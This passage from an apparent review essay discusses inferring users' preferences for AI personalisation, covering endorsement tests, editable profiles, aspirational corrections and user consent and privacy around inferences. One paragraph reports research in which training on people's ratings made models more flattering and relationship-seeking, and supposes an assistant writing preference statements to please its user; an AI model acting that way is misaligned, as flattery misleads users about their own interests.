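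People may also agree too readily. The software in the film experiment had already selected a level for each inference, so people could accept it without thinking. Doing so also gave the model little new information, because the inference came from the choice the person had just made. An agree-or-disagree question like the one in CLIPR's study also makes it easy to agree without thinking. A stricter test would mix in rules inferred from another participant. If people endorsed those almost as often, their approval would be weak evidence that the inferred preferences were their own.

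A study cited in *SciNUP* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well a written profile seemed to represent a listener and how well it worked for recommending music. Sguerra, Lee and Epure (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, examined whether how much people identify with profiles of their own listening depends on factors such as how mainstream their taste is. If it does, average approval could hide a group of users whom the profiles regularly misdescribe.

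Sometimes the user is right to reject an accurate prediction. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) points out that an editable profile lets people express aspirations, which may not match their past behaviour but should still affect what they see. Suppose a traveller always books the cheapest flight, arrives exhausted and wishes they would stop booking this way. They delete "accepts long layovers to save money" from their profile. The deletion makes the assistant do worse on a test of held-out choices. CLIPR's check on revisions would reject the deletion, because the revised set of preferences would fit the old bookings less well.

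The assistant could keep the deleted statement as a record of what the user tends to do, and use the correction to decide what to recommend. If the next search finds a very cheap flight with a nine-hour layover, the assistant can point out the conflict between the user's habit and the correction, and let the user choose. A user who deletes a statement because it is false needs a different response, so it helps to ask whether "accepts long layovers" is false or describes a habit the user dislikes.

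What people approve of in the moment isn't always good for them either. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on people's ratings made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded both traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about the long-term effects. An assistant that learned only from endorsement could write preference statements that please its user.

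### Consent, privacy and correction

People can also object to an inference that is accurate and useful for prediction. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences about people from their ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages it was based on. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They were mostly curious, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

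People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences rated both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. The 82 that were least intrusive and least surprising averaged 4.82. One participant was upset that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated because she hadn't expected her earlier conversations to reveal it, not because it was false.

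Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't worth the system knowing. Some people used ChatGPT for work and didn't want it to remember anything about their family. Others objected when the system treated a task as a personal trait. For example, one had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the system inferred an interest in acting.

People wanted to correct wrong inferences. One imagined replying, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." If an inference was accurate but private, they were more likely to want to restrict who could use it. Average comfort was 3.75 if ChatGPT's maker used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. A flight assistant from another company would be one of these outside tools. Some participants wanted to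 approve each action such a tool took, at least at first.

The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences also came from a research tool, and ChatGPT may draw different ones. Still, a larger survey, *PRISM-X*, had a similar result on consent. Its participants were more favourable to personalisation that asks for their judgements or stated preferences than to personalisation that infers them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also write that methods such as PROSE need the user's explicit consent.

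Monteiro and colleagues note that current AI platforms have memory pages where users can read and delete what the system has stored about them, but these pages cover only part of what their participants wanted. Deleting a memory need not delete a conclusion the system has already drawn from it. For example, a system might store that a user asked for help with a sick note and infer that they have a chronic illness. The researchers say that consumer products usually offer a single opt-out, and propose letting people see the evidence for each inference, correct the inference, set it to expire, or limit who may use it and for what.

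Some recommendation systems already go further than deletion. *CLEAR* describes a deployed recommender that lets users read and edit a plain-language profile of their interests. Edits override what the system inferred and affect both which items it retrieves and how it ranks them. A travel assistant built this way could show "avoids early departures" next to the bookings that suggested it, and let the user restrict it to holidays or keep it from the airline. Asking for permission at every step would soon become tiring, but a general permission given once might cover uses the person never had in mind. Monteiro and colleagues leave open how to balance that effort against that risk.
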